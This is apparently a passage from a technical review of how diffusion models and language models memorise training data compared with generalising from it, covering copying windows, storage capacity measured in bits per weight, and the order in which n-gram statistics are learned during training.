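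The usual test for memorisation of text is extraction. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) give a model the first 32 tokens of a passage and have it generate the most probable next token at each step. The passage counts as memorised if the model reproduces the following 32 tokens exactly.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that a model can also pass such a test by generalising. For example, a model that gives the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it. They compare the trained model with a reference model representing general knowledge of the language. As in the calculation of Marty and colleagues, better predictions mean fewer bits, and unintended memorisation is the number of bits the trained model saves compared with the reference model.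 If the reference model needs 100 bits for a text and the trained model needs 60, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. If the trained model needs 110, it has memorised none.

The choice of definition matters because researchers use "memorization" loosely. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, complain that many papers use it for any kind of learning. One definition in their survey measures how often a language model correctly predicts the next token of its training text, which they point out is just accuracy.

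### How a diffusion model is trained

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. In each training step, a program takes a training image a and mixes it with random numbers ξ from a normal distribution:

x = e^(−t) a + √(1 − e^(−2t)) ξ

If t is close to 0, x is almost the original image, and if t is large, x is almost pure noise. The network receives x and t and predicts ξ. The loss is the squared error of its prediction. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network's predictions to remove the noise a little at a time.

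A perfect solution to this task on a finite training set can only copy training images. The best estimate of the original image is an average of all the training images, weighted by how likely each one is to have produced the noisy input. Suppose an image is a single number, the training set consists of 0 and 1, and the noisy input is 0.6. (This example ignores the factor e^(−t).) If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, both originals are plausible and the best estimate is about 0.52. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the original is about 22,000 times as likely to be 1 as 0, so the best estimate is almost exactly 1. So the perfect solution pulls every picture towards a training image near the end of generation, when little noise is left.

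A classifier can fit every training label and still do well on new images, but a diffusion model that reaches the lowest possible training loss no longer produces anything new. Marion and Wu (2026) see this as the main difference between the two in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*.

### Two training times

Bonnaire and colleagues trained diffusion models on photographs of celebrities' faces, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The training sets contained between 128 and 32,768 faces, and the main network had 4 million weights. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images, counted the copies of training faces and measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real test images.

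Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began much later in large sets than in small ones, at roughly 300 steps per training image. With n images, the window in which the model produces good new images therefore lasts about

300n − 100,000 steps

| Training images | Good images from step | Copying from step | Length of the window |
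|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100,000 | 153,600 | 53,600 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,200 | 207,200 |
| 2,048 | 100,000 | 614,400 | 514,400 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 1,228,800 | 1,128,800 |

Doubling the data from 1,024 to 2,048 images doubles the time before copying begins, but the time needed to learn to make good images stays the same. The window between the two therefore becomes about two and a half times as long. With fewer than about 330 images, there is no window. Doubling the width of the network roughly halved both the learning time and the time before copying.

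Bonnaire and colleagues found that repetition alone cannot explain why copying begins later with larger training sets. At their usual batch size of 512, copying began after 300 steps per image, which is about 154,000 epochs for a set of any size. Each image had therefore appeared equally often when copying began, so the delay could have arisen because larger sets take longer to repeat. To test this, they also used the whole training set at every step. Every image in every set had then appeared equally often after any given number of steps, yet copying still began later with the larger sets.

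Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found that the time before copying grows in proportion to the size of the training set. Marion and Wu confirmed this on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. They also found that, for batches of 16 to 128, copying began earlier in proportion to batch size. If this held for all batch sizes, the two effects would cancel when every step used the whole set. Bonnaire and colleagues trained this way and still found that larger sets delayed copying, so the batch-size relation presumably does not hold for large batches.

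Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the perfect solution. In the example with 0 and 1, the best estimate at low noise jumps from 0 to 1 as the input passes 0.5. More training images mean more such jumps, closer together, and the group thinks networks learn them late because of the spectral bias that Rahaman and colleagues had described. For a simplified network with a fixed first layer, Bonnaire and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues that determine the speed of learning. The large ones, which account for generalisation, do not depend on the number of training images, n. The others, which account for memorisation, shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n when the network is much larger than the training set, so the time to learn the corresponding patterns grows in proportion to n.

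Among results on generators, these come closest to the order that Arpit and colleagues reported. The same network first learns what faces have in common and later learns individual faces, although it could have stored them all. However, image quality does not always improve steadily before copying begins. In Marion and Wu's experiments on CIFAR-10, the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again, a pattern they had not expected and could not explain. They saw no such reversal in similar experiments on ImageNet.

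They also warn that standard quality scores do not reveal copying. A model that perfectly copies its training images produces images with the same statistics as real ones, so its FID is good. In the experiments on faces, FID stayed level when copying began. The loss on test images is a better warning, because it starts to rise before copies appear.

Dataset size affects memorisation separately from training time. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.7 to 83 million weights on 10 to 100,000 ImageNet images. They measured memorisation by how much a generated image reveals about which training set its model had used. Models copied when the training set was below a critical size, which was larger for larger models. The change from copying to generating new images was gradual, over more than a tenfold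 range of training set sizes. They attribute this to some parts of the data being easier to memorise than others. Just above the range in which models copied, images were new but blurred, and more data made them sharper.

### Which items a generator copies first

If generators learn shared patterns first, we might expect them to copy unusual items last. Classifiers fit atypical examples late, which supports this expectation. But generators might instead copy unusual items first, if those items account for most of the loss that remains after a model has learned the common patterns.

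Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, tested this on strings of symbols from an artificial grammar. The grammar replaces each symbol with a pair of new ones and repeats this through four levels. It allows about 6.4 billion strings, and the training set contained 20,000 of them. At one level, the group made some replacement rules much more common than others. The models copied strings made of common parts before strings made of rare parts, although no string occurred twice. Copying was delayed when the training set had more rare parts.

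Common parts also appeared too often in the output before the models copied whole strings. To measure this, the group had to allow for parts that a model produces by following the grammar and that happen to be in the training set too. If P is the share of generated parts that occur in the training set and f is the share expected from the grammar alone, the estimated degree of copying is

λ = (P − f) / (1 − f)

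With f at 0.2 and P at 0.6, λ is 0.5. A model can therefore depend too heavily on familiar pieces while every string it generates is still new. The group also found both effects in image models, which suggests that models shift from general patterns to copies more gradually than a count of whole copies implies.

Morris and colleagues seem to have found the reverse in text. After they trained a model with 20 million weights on 65,536 English passages, it had most strongly memorised those with the rarest words. Of the 20 most memorised passages, 17 contained text in other languages, such as Japanese or Hebrew. But they ranked the passages after training, so the ranking doesn't show which were learned first. Their measure also subtracts whatever a reference model can predict, so a passage made of common phrases has little left to count as memorised.

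### From single words to longer sequences

Language models learn simple statistics first. After the words "a cup of", a prediction based on single-word frequencies would be "the", because "the" is the most common word in English. A prediction based on word pairs would use only "of", while one based on four-word sequences could use the whole phrase and favour "tea". Belrose and colleagues found that language models learn single-word statistics before word pairs, much as image classifiers learn averages before covariances. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), an earlier study by Chang and Bergen, reports that the predictions of four language models first approached single-word frequencies and then moved away from them.

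Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 saved versions of models from different points in training. The models had 14 million to 12 billion weights and used three architectures, one of them a transformer. They compared the probabilities each model gave to tens of thousands of words, in sentences it had not trained on, with probabilities based on sequences of one to five words. During training, the match with single words peaked first, then the match with pairs, and so on up to five.

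A formula using only word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity of meaning to the context explained 86% to 98% of the differences in the models' log-probabilities when the influence of word frequency was strongest. This share later fell, especially for large models, but never below half. The predictions of larger models moved further from single-word frequencies, perhaps because these models can represent more complicated relations.

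This is good evidence that a language model's predictions grow more complex during training, if complexity means the number of words they take into account. Simplicity may not be the reason, however, because single words are also far more common than any particular five-word sequence. The test sentences were new, so the results do not show when models begin to reproduce their training text.

Language models keep the statistics they learn early, just as classifiers keep the linear part of their task. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for small sets of weights that predict the next token from the current one alone when all other candidate weights are set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough, regardless of the model's size. In one model with a billion weights, 0.17% of the weights outside the token tables gave predictions that correlated at 0.959 with true word-pair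 statistics. These subnetworks matched the statistics best more than 2,000 training steps after the full model's predictions had begun to diverge from them.

Searching for such a subnetwork can partly create one, and Chang and Bergen found some even in untrained models, though with lower correlations. The stronger evidence is that removing the subnetworks from fully trained models badly damaged their predictions. The models still depended on these weights long after their output had stopped resembling word-pair predictions.

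### Passages that models learn early

Eichin and colleagues present evidence that memorisation does not start only after generalisation. They studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released many versions from different points in training, and concentrated on a model with a billion weights. They selected 64 passages that the finished model could reproduce, of which 32 occurred more than five times in its training data and 32 occurred at most five times. For comparison, they selected the same numbers of equally common passages that it could not reproduce.

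In a training run of 143,000 steps, the loss on the frequent memorised passages diverged from the loss on the comparison passages by step 256, and the loss on the rare memorised passages did so by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, almost twice the share in the comparison passages. Its score on a basic grammar test first levelled off at about the same time. The group concluded that much memorisation develops while the model is learning basic grammar, or even before.

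For the rare passages, this conclusion is doubtful. If a passage occurs five times at random points in training, the chance that it has appeared by step 1,000 is only about 3%, and by step 10,000 about 30%. Most of these passages must have been easier to predict for some other reason, such as resembling other text. A comparison with models trained without the passages would separate the effect of seeing a passage from the effect of its being easy to predict anyway. Wei, Zhang and colleagues describe a measure of this kind, called counterfactual memorisation. It extends to language models the memorisation score that Lim and colleagues used for human labelling errors.

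The frequent passages are better evidence of early memorisation, since a passage with thousands of copies will have appeared many times by step 1,000. But such a passage is also a pattern that many training examples share, so Chatterjee's coherent-gradient hypothesis would predict that models learn it early. Early memorisation of these passages contradicts the 2017 claim only if we treat every reproduced passage as noise.

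Repetition also seems to keep models from forgetting these passages. Eichin and colleagues calculated whether a training step on other text would raise or lower the loss on each passage. For most of training, training on other text tended to undo what the model had learned about the frequent memorised passages but had little effect on the rare ones. This may explain why models need to see some passages many times but can retain others after a few occurrences.

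### How much a language model can store

Morris and colleagues give a different account, in which language models memorise until their capacity is full and then generalise more.

To measure capacity, they used data with nothing to generalise, as Arpit and colleagues had done with noise. Each training item was a string of 64 tokens, drawn at random from a list of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 tokens carries 11 bits, so a string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, they calculated how many bits the model still needed to encode the whole training set, and subtracted this from the original total to get the amount it had memorised. They repeated this with more and more strings until the amount stopped growing.

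Models with 100,000 to 20 million weights stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a million weights can store about 3.6 million bits, or 5,100 strings. If it trains on 10,000 strings, it can store only about half of their 7 million bits. Representing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the added bits did not store data. These figures are lower limits, because training may not find the best way to store the strings.

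Other methods give different figures:

- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight, based on artificial facts.
- Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to random answers for short inputs, and obtained about 0.785 bits per weight in small transformers.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per weight for a small set of weights added to an existing language model.

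Capacity in bits therefore depends on the model, the data and the training, as we would expect from Arpit and colleagues' notion of effective capacity.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text from the web, after removing duplicates. The loss on new text rose as the training set grew towards a model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the set exceeded it. They suggest that a model has to use what passages have in common when it can no longer store each one separately.

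Each point on their curves is a separate model that has finished training on a different amount of text. The results show that models with too much data to store generalise better. They do not show that any one model memorises first and generalises later, which would contradict the 2017 claim. A diffusion model trained on a few thousand faces, for example, would count as a memoriser in such a comparison because it would end up copying them, even though it had produced good new faces earlier in training.

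A model with spare capacity does not always memorise first. In Song and Ye's experiments on modular division, some small transformers learned the rule without a delay, even though they had more than enough capacity to store the training answers. Only larger ones consistently memorised first, as in grokking. The order depended on whether memorising or generalising took less time. As models grew, both became faster, but memorising sped up more.

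### Repetition, single-pass training and scale

Arpit and colleagues trained their networks on the same images many times, so the networks could fit the noise after learning the patterns. Large language models typically see most of their training text only once or a few times. A model that sees each passage only once cannot return to those it failed to fit, so it may never reach the late stage in which it memorises the whole training set.

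Repeating text brings that stage closer. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes a model trained for several epochs on the same 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but the calculated upper bound on its loss on new text was lowest after about one epoch and then rose. The actual loss could be lower than this bound, so the best time to stop may have come later. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites the developers of SmolLM2, a small language model, who saw an early plateau when they repeated mathematics data for about ten epochs.

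Large language models are also trained on too much text to memorise all of it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model from 2024, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. If their estimate of 3.6 bits per weight holds at that size, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or roughly 0.002 bits per token. It can still reproduce particular passages, especially repeated ones, but it cannot have memorised the average one. In their experiments, models trained on very large sets of deduplicated text reproduced training passages hardly more often than unseen ones.

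Studies disagree about how model size affects the timing of memorisation. Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger diffusion models started copying sooner, as did Marion and Wu. Earlier work had found that larger language models memorise faster, but Eichin and colleagues report that their results on Pythia contradict this. Small models may therefore be poor guides to what a large one will memorise. Biderman and colleagues point to a study in which partly trained versions of a language model predicted its final memorisation better than fully trained smaller models did.
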